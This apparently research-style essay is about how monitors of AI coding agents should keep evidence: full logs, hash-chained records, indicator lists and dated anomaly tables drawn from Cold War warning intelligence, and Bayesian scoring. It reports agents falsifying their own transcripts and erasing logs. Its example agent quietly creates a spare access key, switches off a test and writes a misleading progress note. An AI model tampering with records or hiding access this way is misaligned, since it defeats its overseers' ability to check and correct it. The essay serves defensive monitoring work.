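Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts suggests a cheaper approach, which is to run a simple text search over everything and have a model read only the matches. This works well when the target leaves distinctive text, such as a web address. Investigators could find new access keys in much the same way. Misleading progress notes would be far harder to search for, since the note at step 187 uses the same words as thousands of honest ones.

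### Whether the record is true

A complete log is also less useful if an agent can change it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident put considerable effort into changing theirs, because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated showed, in places, a different command from the one the agent had run. All the cases they saw were small in scale.

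OpenAI's account is more reassuring than the outside researchers'. OpenAI found attempts to erase or falsify outputs and message logs, but reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though they may refer to different copies of the record, and the outside researchers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. Until someone explains the difference, it seems unwise to treat a transcript as proof of what an agent ran.

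Shah and Kathrotia would have the harness, meaning the software that runs between calls to the model and carries out its commands, write the log to a store that the agent cannot modify. Each record would also include a hash of the one before it. If rᵢ is the record of step i and H is the hash function, then

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Altering the record of step 31 changes its hash, h₃₁, and every later hash up to h₂₀₀. An auditor who has stored a copy of h₂₀₀ elsewhere can recompute the chain and see that the final hash no longer matches the copy. In tests on 240 agent runs with planted faults, the deterministic part of this record-keeping added only microseconds of delay.

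The chain makes tampering evident but does not prevent it, and it offers no protection if the harness itself is compromised. It also preserves any false entries the harness logs, so the harness should record the commands it executed and the results it received, rather than rely on the agent's account of what it ran.

Some facts never enter the log. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of existing agent trajectories in which the logs rarely included approvals and never timestamps. In the migration, an engineer might have approved the second access key in a chat window. Without a record of that approval, someone reading the transcript later could easily mistake an authorised step for a suspicious one.

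### The migration, a year later

The full log keeps all four odd steps in their original order and wording. It also keeps their context, such as the settings file as the agent saw it, the error from the failing test that the agent then switched off, and any reason the agent wrote down for making a second key.

Suppose that key sits unused for eleven months, and then a stranger uses it to copy the customer records. An investigator can search the stored transcripts for the key's identifier, find step 122 within minutes, and read back to steps 78 and 31. That search would find nothing if the company deleted transcripts after six months. The company can also search the transcripts of its other migrations for spare keys and cancel any that nobody needs.

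But during those eleven months, the stored transcript would have contained all four steps, and nobody would have had a particular reason to open it.

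## Keeping a list of warning signs and a dated record of anomalies

The third retention rule combines an indicator list with an indications chronology, partly to give somebody a reason to open a stored transcript.

American intelligence analysts developed both tools after the Second World War, largely to avoid another Pearl Harbor. Cynthia Grabo, whom Army Intelligence recruited shortly after the attack, spent 25 years as a researcher and writer for the Watch Committee. This group of officials from several agencies met every week to judge whether a hostile state was preparing for war. Grabo explained the committee's methods in a classified handbook in the early 1970s.

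*Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), a condensed and unclassified edition, distinguishes indicators from indications, which people often confuse. An indicator is a step that an adversary would or might take in preparing to attack, and an indication is evidence that something of the kind is happening. In the database migration, "the agent creates access that the task does not need" would be an indicator, and the second key at step 122 would be an indication. An indication need not match anything on a list. It can be a rumour, a photograph or the absence of something, such as the silence of the Japanese carriers in November 1941.

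### Indicator lists

American and British agencies began writing indicator lists in about 1948. Grabo's 1987 monograph, *Warning Intelligence*, traces them to the threats of the early Cold War, particularly the Soviet blockade of West Berlin. In the first volume of *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (1972), Grabo repeats a story that she does not vouch for. President Truman, faced with many conflicting reports about Soviet plans, supposedly asked who was keeping track of them all.

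The early lists treated the communist countries as a single bloc. During the 1950s analysts wrote special lists for Berlin, the Taiwan Strait and Southeast Asia. The agencies later replaced many of these with agreed lists, one for the Soviet Union and another for China. The lists also became more detailed. Instead of the single item "mobilization of manpower", a list might have a dozen items, each naming one action a state takes when it calls up troops.

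Patton, in *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, an insider's account of the same warning effort, describes plans for lists tailored to what a particular observer could see. Embassy staff in Moscow, for example, might notice closed subway stations or fire engines missing from their usual places, either of which could suggest that the city was preparing for air raids. A monitor's list needs similar detail, such as whether an agent made a new access key when it already had one that worked, because a monitor can't look up "seeks power" in a log.

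Analysts drew on three kinds of knowledge to write a list. The basic items came from logic and long precedent, because every army must supply its troops, move or at least alert them, and give the order before it attacks. Similarly, an agent that intends to get back into a database after its task ends needs some means of access.

Most improvements to the lists came from knowledge of the adversary's doctrine (its military rules and practices), which made the items more specific. The closest equivalents for a coding agent are its instructions, its permissions and the known habits of its underlying model. If a model tends to disable failing tests, its developers can add that to the list, with a note that it is often harmless.

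Analysts also studied what the adversary had done in recent crises. Grabo preferred crises that had ended in military action, because otherwise nobody could be sure which of the observed steps had been preparations for it. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 was especially useful, and analysts refined the Soviet lists afterwards. AI companies can use their own incidents in the same way. Since the Hugging Face break-in, a list for OpenAI's agents could reasonably include messages between agents that the company means to keep apart. But Grabo warned that old crises become less useful as armies change, and AI models change much faster.

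Some lists sorted indicators by how long before an attack they should occur. Patton sets out four stages, from long-range preparations to steps taken just before the attack. By the time Grabo wrote her handbook, most lists had dropped the stages because real preparations seldom followed them. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia had mobilised and moved to the border in early May, more than three months before the invasion. One regiment reportedly received its ammunition on 9 May and then had to give it back. In Hungary in 1956, the Soviet army made all its preparations in a few days. A monitor should likewise take a spare key as seriously at step 5 as at step 195.

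### What the lists were good for

According to Grabo, most analysts and military attachés left the list in the safe or somewhere in the office, although in theory they all consulted it often. Attachés had a better sense of what was odd in their area than any list could give them, and they could never observe many of the items on it. Analysts who had helped to write the list rarely needed to look anything up. She thought writing it might be the most useful part, because it made specialists work out in detail what an attack would require.

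A list did help in a crisis, when analysts could use it to check which steps had happened and which had not. Grabo warned them not to confuse a step that had not occurred with one they had no way of detecting. "No evidence of mobilisation" is reassuring only if somebody has checked the places where reservists report for duty. Similarly, a monitor that reads only the agent's coding session cannot tell whether anyone has used the second key, because that would appear in the database's access log.

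Grabo expected only a small fraction of the items on a long list to occur even in a major crisis, and expected analysts to detect only a fraction of those. Suppose a list has 100 items, 20 of them happen, and analysts detect five. Five out of 100 looks reassuring, even though the country is about to attack. Every crisis also included steps that nobody had listed. Grabo concluded that ticking off items had never produced warning and never would. She still wanted analysts to list steps they would probably never detect, in case somebody happened to detect one.

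Counting ticks also treats all items as equal, but some measures, such as full national mobilisation or the release of nuclear weapons to commanders, almost never happen in peacetime. Grabo objected to officials who dismissed all indicators as ambiguous, and advised analysts to ask how rare a step was, including in crises that had ended without war. An AI company can answer this question better than she could because it has many similar runs to compare.

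Copple (2024) is more sceptical. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple argues that dividing warnings into "ambiguous" and "unambiguous" gives policymakers a false sense of security, using the cases of Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War, which began with a surprise attack on Israel. Copple and Grabo disagree less than they seem to, because Grabo thought that some military steps were unmistakable but accepted that a government which had taken all of them could still call off its attack. Neither view supports a company that waits for an unmistakable sign before investigating an agent's actions.

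In the 1972 handbook, Grabo also advised analysts not to make a heading for every item on the list and then wait for reports to file under them. They would end up with many nearly empty headings and a pile of reports that didn't fit under any of them. A monitor would have the same problem if its memory were a form with one box per indicator. It would have nowhere to record step 31 unless somebody had thought to list "opens a settings file".

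### The indications chronology

Grabo valued the indications chronology more highly than any other method for this work. The analyst writes a brief entry for each known development, reported fact, alleged plan or rumour that might point to hostile action or is otherwise abnormal, and keeps the entries in chronological order. An entry should mark doubtful information as doubtful and name the source where possible. Each item must have some possible bearing on the danger, even a remote one, but the analyst does not have to prove that the entries are connected.

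A chronology can hold much that a summary omits. An analyst who summarises a crisis for senior officials has no time to consider every fragment, let alone include it, and may convey only what Grabo called "a rather generalized impression" of the evidence. In a chronology, which Grabo called a catch-all for anomalies, the same analyst can record an item that makes no sense yet. She wrote that "all crises are made up of anomalies", though she accepted that some anomalies lead nowhere.

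Recording an anomaly is a much smaller step than raising an alarm. Grabo wanted analysts to hold on to an anomaly until they were reasonably sure that the report was wrong or had a really satisfactory innocent explanation, and not to accept an explanation just because it was the most comforting. But she also wrote that a responsible analyst would rarely, if ever, alert anyone because of a single report. A monitor that records only what it judges relevant tends to combine the decisions to record and to alert, because it usually leaves a step out of its note if it sees nothing worrying there. With a chronology, a monitor can conclude that step 31 is almost certainly harmless and record it anyway.

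Each entry goes under the date when the event happened, even if the analyst learns of it weeks later. A government's secret decision often leads to actions in several fields at about the same time. A change in propaganda and a secret call-up of reservists may seem unrelated if the reports arrive a month apart, but they seem less so once the analyst sees that both happened in the same week. A chronology would also have put Tokyo's question about the waters of Pearl Harbor close to Kita's reply, regardless of which the codebreakers read first.

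Grabo gives the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as one example of a missed link. One group of analysts studied the Soviet Union and Berlin, another studied Latin America, and they worked largely apart. In September Moscow announced an extraordinary increase in the combat readiness of its forces. Analysts saw only in retrospect that this had probably coincided with the arrival of the first strategic missiles in Cuba. A shared chronology might well have placed the two events side by side. It might also have included several meaningless coincidences, and analysts would have had to tell the real link from these without knowing about the missiles.

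The chronology should also include significant actions by the analyst's own side, because they may explain what the adversary did next. The record of the migration should include such actions too, for example if an engineer approved the second key.

Keeping these records on paper took a lot of work. Patton describes card files with one item per card, kept in three sets sorted by subject, date and apparent target of attack. Patton also describes rolls of shelf paper on which staff charted developments by date. The staff gave up some methods that took too much time and too many people. A database can store each entry once and sort the entries in all three ways.

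### What to throw away

Grabo's advice on discarding material seems inconsistent. She told analysts to keep more rather than less when in doubt, but also said they could throw away a large amount of paper once they had briefly recorded an item in the chronology. After a crisis, she said, they could destroy most of the other data and keep the chronology indefinitely.

This advice conflicts with full logging, but Grabo was writing for people who kept paper files, and she listed saving file space among the method's advantages. Storage is now so cheap that a company has little reason to destroy transcripts to save space.

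An entry is also a very short summary. "Created a second access key" does not record what the key allowed its holder to read, or whether the agent had had trouble with the first key. Without the transcript, nobody can find out. Grabo wrote in 1972 that most analysts' research files on China's entry into the Korean War no longer existed, and that going back to the raw reports would be almost impossible. She also urged offices not to throw out studies of old crises just because nobody had asked for them. Studies of the Soviet response to the Hungarian revolt of 1956 attracted little interest for ten years, until trouble in Czechoslovakia revived it in the summer of 1968.

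A monitor can keep both the dated entries and the full log, with each entry pointing to the part of the log it describes. The entry gives a reader a reason to open the log and shows where to look, and the reader can check the entry against the log. Grabo's advice becomes useful again if the company has to delete the log, for example because it contains customers' personal data. The company could then keep a few lines about the run for much longer, provided that they made sense without the log and contained no names or passwords.

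### Four rows for the migration

A monitor can keep its chronology as a table, with one row for each oddity. Suppose that the company wrote three indicators before the migration began:

- A: The agent creates access that the task does not need.
- B: The agent switches off or weakens a test, log or alert.
- C: The agent's report leaves out a change to access or to a check.

By the end of the run, the table might include these rows:

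| Time | Event | Source | Expected | Indicator | Innocent explanation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 31 | Opened a settings file and changed nothing | Log, step 31 | Opens only files the migration uses | Unmatched | Looking for a server address | Open: what else was in the file? |
| Step 78 | Switched off a failing test | Log, step 78 | Repairs the test or reports the failure | B | Test checked the old database's layout | Open: ask the test's owner |
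| Step 122 | Created a second access key while the first still worked | Log, step 122 | Uses the key it already has | A | Two scripts running at the same time | Open: does a second script exist? |
| Step 187 | Wrote "tidied up access and config", with no mention of the key or the test | Log, step 187 | Lists both changes | C | Progress notes are often vague | Open: ask for a full list of changes |

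Step 31 matches none of the three indicators, so a monitor that recorded only matches would have dropped it. Step 187 matches indicator C, but the monitor can see this only because it kept the rows for steps 78 and 122. Without a record of the key, it could not have noticed that the progress note left the key out.

The "expected" column is probably the hardest to fill in, because the monitor has to know what a normal migration looks like. During the Cuban missile crisis, American intelligence received reports that some Soviet units were at "combat readiness number one". Grabo recalls that the people responsible for warning could not find out in time whether this was the highest level of readiness or the lowest. Somebody found the answer in Soviet documents after the crisis. She wanted computers to store such reference facts. For a monitor, they would include the company's rules on access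 keys and its records of earlier migrations.

Putting the innocent explanation in a separate column keeps it from replacing the event. A running summary that says the agent "switched off an outdated test" mixes what happened with an excuse for it. With the table, a reader can reject the excuse and still have a record of what happened. The status column records later findings without removing the event. If an engineer confirms that two scripts needed separate keys, the monitor marks the row as explained but keeps it, in case the engineer is wrong.

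The table also avoids the gradual loss that affects a running summary. If cₜ is the chronology after step t, then

cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + rₜ

where rₜ stands for any new rows, often none, that the monitor adds after reading that step. The monitor may update the status of an old row, but it does not rewrite the event. The settings file therefore does not have to survive 90 rewrites before the agent makes the second key.

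The drawback is that the table grows. If the monitor also records some of the stranger crashes and permission errors, and finishes with 30 rows of 100 tokens each, the table will be 3,000 tokens long. Reading it with every step brings the total to at most 200 × (2,500 + 3,000) = 1.1 million tokens, which is nearly twice as much as with a 500-token note but only about 2 per cent of what full rereading requires.

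Software can easily record both when an event happened and when the monitor received information about it. The two times may differ if several agents work in parallel or if another system's log arrives late. Grabo arranged entries only by the date of the event, which is the right order for finding connections. But also recording the time of receipt would help an investigator establish what information the monitor had at step 122, and so judge its performance with less hindsight.

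The model that writes the rows still has to identify which steps are odd. Grabo raised a similar concern about computers in 1972, writing that choosing what to put into the machine might be the most critical decision of all and would normally fall to someone fairly junior. In a monitoring system, the cheapest model may well make that choice, since whichever model makes it has to read every step. The threshold for giving a step a row is much lower than for including it in a summary, but a step that looks entirely ordinary will be left out of both.

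### Objections to the method

Critics often complained that Grabo's method made coincidences look like connections. A chronology puts unrelated events side by side because they happened at the same time, and a suspicious reader can see a plot in them. Grabo conceded that the criticism was fair for analysts who included everything they could find to make a situation look ominous.

This problem is probably serious even for careful monitors. Suppose, as a rough figure, that each step of an honest run has a 2 per cent chance of producing an oddity worth a row, independently of the other steps. A run of 200 steps will then produce four rows on average, and about 57 per cent of honest runs will produce at least four. Having four rows is therefore very weak evidence against the agent in the migration. The content of the rows and how well they fit together matter more than their number.

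Grabo replied that, once a crisis was over, people nearly always judged more of the information relevant than they had at the time. This support is weaker than it seems, because the hindsight bias that Fischhoff measured can affect such judgements. Grabo was also reasoning from crises, in which at least some of the anomalies turned out to be real warnings. A fairer test would include quiet months in which analysts' records looked just as suspicious but nothing happened. AI companies can run such a test by having a monitor keep the same kind of table for runs they know to be clean.

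She also argued that large military ventures have wide effects. A country preparing for a major war will probably show anomalies in its diplomacy, railways and newspapers, so analysts should consider a broad range of them. This argument seems sound for armies, but it applies less well to software agents.

 An agent that wants to keep a single access key needs only a few steps to get it, and may leave few traces elsewhere.

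Other critics accused indications analysts of crying wolf. Grabo answered that experienced analysts had sometimes calmed people down, because someone who has collected the facts carefully can put an alarming rumour in perspective. Patton thought that having several agencies review the evidence together had also reduced false alarms.

Grabo's evidence that the method worked is mixed. She credits it with a good record, including correct forecasts of the North Korean attack on South Korea and the Chinese intervention in 1950, but later in the same book she writes that American intelligence was not even alert to the possibility of the North Korean attack. The 1972 handbook suggests how both statements could be partly true. By the spring of 1950, two small groups of indications analysts were gravely concerned that the communist bloc was preparing to attack in one or more areas, but policymakers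 probably never saw their reports.

Grabo admitted that a chronology takes a great deal of time and conscientious effort, and thought this was the main reason analysts prepared so few. She believed the effort saved time later, because an analyst with a good chronology had already done much of the research for a report and could write it quickly. This works only if somebody starts the chronology early. She told analysts to drop even the chronology in a sudden crisis if they needed the time to read new material.

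Maintaining the table costs about a dollar per migration if the monitor's model costs a dollar per million tokens. A company with a million such runs a year would pay about $1.1 million, roughly twice the cost of having the model read every transcript once. Updating the table every ten steps would cut this to about $560,000, because the monitor would reread the table only 20 times per run.

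## How much evidence is lost when each event is judged alone

The table for the migration shows which steps were odd, but not how much weight each one deserves. The likelihood ratio measures that weight. It is the probability of an observation if there is trouble, divided by its probability if there is none. If agents create a spare key in 6 per cent of bad runs and 2 per cent of sound ones, a spare key has a ratio of 3. A ratio above 1 is evidence of trouble, a ratio below 1 is evidence against it, and a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way.

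The ratio acts on the odds of trouble, which are the probability of trouble divided by the probability of no trouble. A 1 per cent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 99. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

With several observations, the monitor multiplies by each ratio in turn. This requires the observations to be independent among sound runs and also among bad runs, meaning that within either group, one odd step makes another no more or less likely.

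### Twenty odd steps in 200

Suppose that a step looks odd 5 per cent of the time in a sound run and 10 per cent of the time in a bad one. An odd step then has a ratio of 2. A normal step is very slight evidence that the run is sound, with a ratio of 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. If 20 of a run's 200 steps are odd, the combined ratio is

2²⁰ × (0.90/0.95)¹⁸⁰ ≈ 62

If one run in 100 is bad, this raises the chance of trouble from 1 per cent to about 39 per cent. The result depends heavily on the number of odd steps:

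| Odd steps in 200 | Combined ratio | Chance of trouble, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.04% |
| 15 | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 62 | 39% |
| 25 | 2,600 | 96% |

The number of odd steps averages 10 in sound runs and 20 in bad runs, so the count separates them fairly well. A company that investigated every run with 20 or more odd steps would catch about 53 per cent of the bad runs and investigate about 0.3 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 of them bad, it would open about 80 investigations, about two thirds of them into bad runs.

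Suppose the monitor keeps only events with a ratio above 10. No step in any of these runs qualifies, so it keeps nothing and cannot distinguish a run with 25 odd steps from a run with ten. Each decision to discard a step looks sensible, because a single odd step raises the chance of trouble only from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, too little to justify an investigation. The mistake is to decide what to remember using a standard suited to raising an alarm.

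### What a count keeps

In this example, the monitor needs to remember only the number of odd steps and the length of the run. There are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ ways to arrange 20 odd steps among 200, and all of them have the same combined ratio, so knowing which steps were odd adds no evidence about whether the run is sound or bad. Statisticians call a summary that keeps all the relevant evidence a sufficient statistic.

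A count is sufficient only for a particular question, and only if the assumptions behind it are right. An investigator can't use it to find out whether the agent switched off a log before or after copying some records, or which runs opened a settings file that has since leaked. The count can also mislead a monitor. The invented migration had four notable steps, and if nothing else in it qualified as odd, its combined ratio would be about 0.0004. A monitor relying on the count would clear the agent almost completely, because the count leaves out everything that made those four steps worrying, including their order and the fact that three of them concerned access or checks.

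A running summary could carry a count without any loss. The monitor can add up the logarithms of the ratios instead of multiplying the ratios themselves, so that after step t the score is

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + log₂ Lₜ

where Lₜ is the ratio for that step. An odd step adds 1 and a normal step subtracts 0.078. This has the same form as the formula for a running summary, so rewriting a note many times need not destroy weak evidence. The trouble is that a summariser normally writes prose, and "a few minor oddities" describes ten odd steps as well as it describes 20. An instruction to keep a tally would fix this, at least for the kinds of oddity that somebody thought to tally.

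A full log allows a company to make any count later, but something still has to go through all 200 steps and classify them.

The indications chronology keeps the odd steps, in order and with their details, but usually leaves out the normal ones. Someone who multiplied the ratios in a table of ten odd steps would get 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and conclude that the chance of trouble was 91 per cent. For a 200-step run, the correct figure is 0.04 per cent, and a sound run of that length has ten odd steps on average. This is a precise version of the complaint that chronologies make everything look sinister. To fix the problem, the monitor only has to record how many steps it examined as well as how many it found odd.

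### One event, several reports

All these calculations assume that steps are independent, but in agent trajectories they often aren't. An agent that meets a permission error may try the same command five times. A monitor that counts these as five odd steps multiplies the odds by 32, when it should multiply them by little more than 2. If the 20 odd steps in the example were ten events that each appeared twice, the combined ratio would be about 0.06 instead of 62.

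Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who applied Bayes' theorem to the agency's evidence on Cuba, argued in *A Theorem for Prediction* that each event had to count once, however many reports described it. Otherwise, an event that many sources described would outweigh a more significant one that few had noticed. He treated successive photographs of one missile site under construction as a single item, and did the same with broadcasts on a single propaganda theme. If an agent switches off a failing test, a monitor's chronology should likewise have one row for that event, even if the agent mentions it again in a commit message and a progress note.

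Dependence can also make evidence stronger. *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966) gives the example of a murder in which the fatal blow came from behind and to the left, and the suspect is left-handed. Edwards observed that the two facts together count for far more than either would suggest alone. Similarly, the vague progress note at step 187 means almost nothing in a run where access did not change, but rather more in a run where the agent had just made itself a second key. A monitor that rated the note alone and then discarded it would miss most of its value.

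### How small a memory can be

A score or count can still take many values. *Learning with Finite Memory* (Hellman and Cover, 1970) studies a memory with only m possible states, like a dial with m positions. After each observation, a fixed rule moves the dial based only on its current position and the new observation. The rule may involve chance. After a very long run of observations, the dial's position determines the verdict.

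If sound and bad runs are equally common, the long-run probability of a wrong verdict cannot fall below

1 / (1 + γ^((m−1)/2))

where γ is the largest likelihood ratio that any observation can have, divided by the smallest. In the example, γ is 2/0.947, or about 2.11. With eight positions, the limit is 6.8 per cent, however long the run.

This is a special case of their result for any starting probabilities. If π₀ and π₁ are the proportions of sound and bad runs, the limit is

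(2√(π₀π₁γ^(m−1)) − 1) / (γ^(m−1) − 1)

as long as γ^(m−1) is at least as large as the odds in favour of the commoner kind of run. If 1 per cent of runs are bad, a dial with eight positions has an error rate of at least 0.93 per cent, barely better than the 1 per cent that a monitor would achieve by always answering "sound". With seven positions or fewer, the condition fails and the dial is no use at all, because no position can be strong enough evidence to overcome odds of 99 to 1.

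A rule can come as close to the limit as its designer likes. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes such a rule as a "saturable counter". The dial moves up one position after the observation that most favours trouble, moves down one after the observation that most favours a sound run, and ignores everything else. When the dial is at either end, an observation that would normally move it back does so only with a small probability. The dial therefore spends most of its time at the ends, where, as *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) explains, mistakes are less likely. Hellman and Cover (1971) proved in *On Memory Saved by Randomization* that for a memory of any fixed size, there are problems on which every rule that doesn't use chance does little better than a coin toss, while a two-position dial that uses chance is almost always right.

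The counter is the best mathematical argument for keeping only the most telling events, because it shows that a monitor with tiny memory and an endless run loses almost nothing by waiting for them. But the counter counts the events with the highest available ratio as the most telling, even if that ratio is only 2, and it also responds to the strongest evidence of innocence. A filter with a fixed threshold of 10 would discard an event with a ratio of 2, and it ignores evidence of innocence. A monitor also has only 200 steps, so it can't wait for the most telling events.

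In practice, a monitor usually has enough memory for this kind of evidence. Eight positions take up three bits. Sixteen take up four bits and lower the limit for equally common runs to about 0.4 per cent. A note of 500 tokens can hold far more. Even an exact count of odd steps would give the wrong verdict about 8.6 per cent of the time after 200 steps, because a run of that length contains limited evidence. What the monitor stores matters more than the size of its memory. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules*, point out that storing the raw sequence is wasteful when a count would do. For example, eight positions can record the exact sequence of only three steps.

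### The silence of the carriers

The 180 normal steps in the example matter as much as the 20 odd ones, even though each shows only that nothing odd happened. Silence also mattered before Pearl Harbor, when Americans monitoring Japanese radio traffic stopped hearing the carriers.

Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, built a Bayesian model of how a naval analyst should have interpreted that silence. They divided the Pacific into triangles and the last ten days before the attack into half-days. They estimated the probability that the Americans would hear nothing for half a day at 0.8 if the carriers were in Japanese home waters or the open ocean, 0.5 if they were near a likely target such as Oahu or Manila Bay, and 0.2 if they were around the Japanese-held islands that included the Marshalls, where American analysts expected plenty of radio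 traffic. Half a day of silence was therefore four times as probable with the carriers in the open ocean as with them in the Marshalls, where the radio unit in Hawaii had reported carrier aircraft.

The model also includes the possibility that the Americans could not hear. Blum and Paté-Cornell gave one listening station a 70 per cent chance of working properly and the other a 90 per cent chance. If neither worked, silence would be equally likely wherever the carriers were, so it would be no evidence of their location.

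The Office of Naval Intelligence took the silence to mean that the carriers were in port. Some reports it received read "Nothing to indicate Fleet out of home waters", which could mean either that there was evidence the fleet was at home or that there was no evidence at all. In the model, silence is equally likely whether the carriers are in home waters or in the open ocean, so silence alone could not show where they were. But each quiet day made an imminent attack on Manila less likely and raised the probability that the carriers had gone somewhere else.

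From documents of the time, Blum and Paté-Cornell estimated an initial chance of 9.5 per cent that Oahu was the target and 85.5 per cent that it was Manila Bay. By 6 December, after ten days of silence, the modelled chance of an attack on Oahu within a week was only 2.5 per cent. Yet the best decision under the model was to issue an alert for Oahu on 2 December, when the probability was too small to show up on their graph. Even a tiny probability justified an alert because they assumed that an unexpected strike on Oahu would be 100,000 times as bad as an alert. They acknowledge that no document supports the values they assigned to these outcomes and that the alert is sensitive to them.

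The silence probably carried even less information than it does in the model. The model multiplies in a new ratio for each half-day, as if the carriers decided every twelve hours whether to use their radios. But a fleet ordered to stay silent for a whole voyage will be silent on the fifth day if it was silent on the fourth. Twenty half-days of silence may be closer to one long event than to 20 separate ones.

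The three retention rules differ greatly in how they handle events that did not happen. A summary describes what happened, so it will seldom mention that the agent never reported its second key. A search of the full log would find no such report, but somebody has to think of searching and know that the log would have included the report if the agent had made one.

An indicator list can include an absence, such as "the agent does not report a new key by the end of the run". The monitor can then check at a definite time and record the result in the chronology as an ordinary row. Suppose honest agents report a new key 90 per cent of the time and dishonest ones 40 per cent of the time. A failure to report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.1, or 6, in favour of dishonesty, which is stronger evidence than any odd step in the earlier example.

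### People rate, machines combine

Edwards believed that people could judge single items of evidence reasonably well but were poor at combining them, so he wanted people to judge each item and a computer to do the multiplication. He called this probabilistic information processing, or PIP, and the US Air Force paid for much of the research.

In one experiment, subjects knew that a bag of poker chips was either 60 per cent blue and 40 per cent red or the reverse. They drew chips one at a time, putting each one back, and estimated the probability that the bag was mostly blue. The difference between the numbers of blue and red chips drawn is a sufficient statistic, so subjects needed to keep track of only that number. When blue led by 25, the correct probability was above 99.99 per cent, but subjects typically answered between 80 and 90 per cent. Edwards called this failure to extract all the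 certainty in the evidence "conservatism".

In his main test of PIP, subjects studied a 50-page history of an imaginary world up to 1975, then played Pentagon duty officers. They used reports from radar, satellites and intelligence sources to weigh five possible wars against continued peace. One group estimated likelihood ratios, which a computer then combined. Other groups combined the evidence themselves. By Zlotnick's account, when subjects' own ratings implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of a war, their overall judgement was typically about 2 to 1. When the ratings implied 19 to 1 in favour of peace, they said about 6 to 1.

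Edwards concluded that PIP was at least twice as efficient as the next best system, and four or five times (his report gives both figures) as efficient as one modelled on current practice. Nobody could calculate the right odds for an invented crisis, so he rated the systems by how little information they needed to reach the generally agreed answer. An overconfident system would also do well on that test, so the result does not show that PIP was more accurate. A smaller experiment offers better support because it had correct answers. In that experiment, PIP did far better than people who estimated the odds directly, and its results were roughly comparable with the ideal ones, though sometimes too extreme.

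People can also be too confident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a 2025 study of about 2,000 national security officials, found them overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. It also reports that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Someone could well be too slow to add up many weak signals and still be too sure of their final conclusion.

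The division of labour suits AI monitoring well, because a language model can classify each step and a few lines of ordinary code can keep a running score. Edwards preferred real frequencies to human estimates where they existed, but thought that military commanders would seldom have them. A company with thousands of similar migrations is better placed to measure them.

### The CIA's trials

The CIA began testing these ideas in 1967 with a replay of the Cuban missile crisis, using the evidence available in 1962. In Zlotnick's account, the analysis began with odds of 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union sending strategic missiles to Cuba. The odds were 3 to 1 against by mid-September 1962 and even by the end of the first week of October. This shift did not require any dramatic item of evidence. One set of reports, in which a Cuban (possibly Che Guevara) boasted that Cuba would soon be the "buckle"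 in a belt of bases, had a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and the analysts thought the reports only 50 per cent reliable.

The replay is encouraging but weak evidence, because the people who chose the ratios in 1967 knew that the missiles had been there. Zlotnick also found that merging reports into events left few items, so the starting odds strongly influenced the result. He recommended running the calculation several times with different figures. Changing one figure makes a large difference in the 200-step example, where 20 odd steps raise the chance of trouble to about 39 per cent if 5 per cent of steps are odd when nothing is wrong, but to only about 3 per cent if that rate is 7 per cent.

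In September 1969, six CIA analysts took part in a live trial, which avoided hindsight, on whether the Soviet Union would attack China that month. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* compares their weekly intuitive estimates with probabilities calculated from their ratings of individual events, which could include absences, such as the Soviet army not calling up its reserves. For five of the analysts, the calculated probability of war was always lower than the intuitive one, and no war came. The sixth, who had started at 85 per cent, ended up with calculated figures higher than his intuitive ones. This is roughly what would happen if the method simply pushed every opinion further from the middle, so a single month without a war is weak evidence of its accuracy.

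Fisk was more confident about another benefit, which was that the trial left a record of how much weight each analyst had given to each event. Before the trial, analysts accused one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check. The record showed that one analyst had treated the Soviet premier's visit to Peking as irrelevant, while another had seen it as a powerful sign of peace.

The agency then produced regular Bayesian reports on possible wars in Indochina, the Middle East and between the Soviet Union and China. Schweitzer explains in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* that analysts submitted short, dated items and everyone then rated the combined list. An Israeli minister's remark that the economy was "one of war and scarcity" might raise the estimated chance of an Israeli attack from 10 to 12 per cent. Enough items of this size could outweigh a single striking one. To account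 for events that had not happened, the coordinator sometimes also asked how likely it was that only the listed events would have occurred. By 1976 the reports had correctly predicted that several wars would not happen, but they had not yet been tested on the harder case of a war that did.

In theory, this method needs almost no memory. Edwards noted that once the computer has processed an independent item, it can discard the item and keep only the new odds. CIA analysts, however, had to review their old evidence from time to time because, as Zlotnick found in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, evidence goes out of date. In the summer of 1962, for example, Soviet leaders gave assurances that their aid to Cuba was purely defensive. These assurances deserved less weight with each month that passed, since the leaders could change their minds. Schweitzer's office dropped the oldest ratings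 and recalculated the odds from a fixed period of recent evidence.

Both corrections require a record of the individual items. If an engineer explains at step 150 that migrations routinely need two keys, the monitor should remove the weight it gave to the second key at step 122. It can do this easily if it kept a row for that step, but not if it kept only the total.

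## What is left out when relevance is judged at the time

Judged-relevance filtering works only if a model can tell, as it reads, which details will matter later. The best evidence on how well models do this comes from compaction, in which an agent running out of context window summarizes its work, discards the original history and continues from the summary. Several groups studied compaction in 2026 by tracking instructions they knew would matter later.

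### "Don't act until I tell you to"

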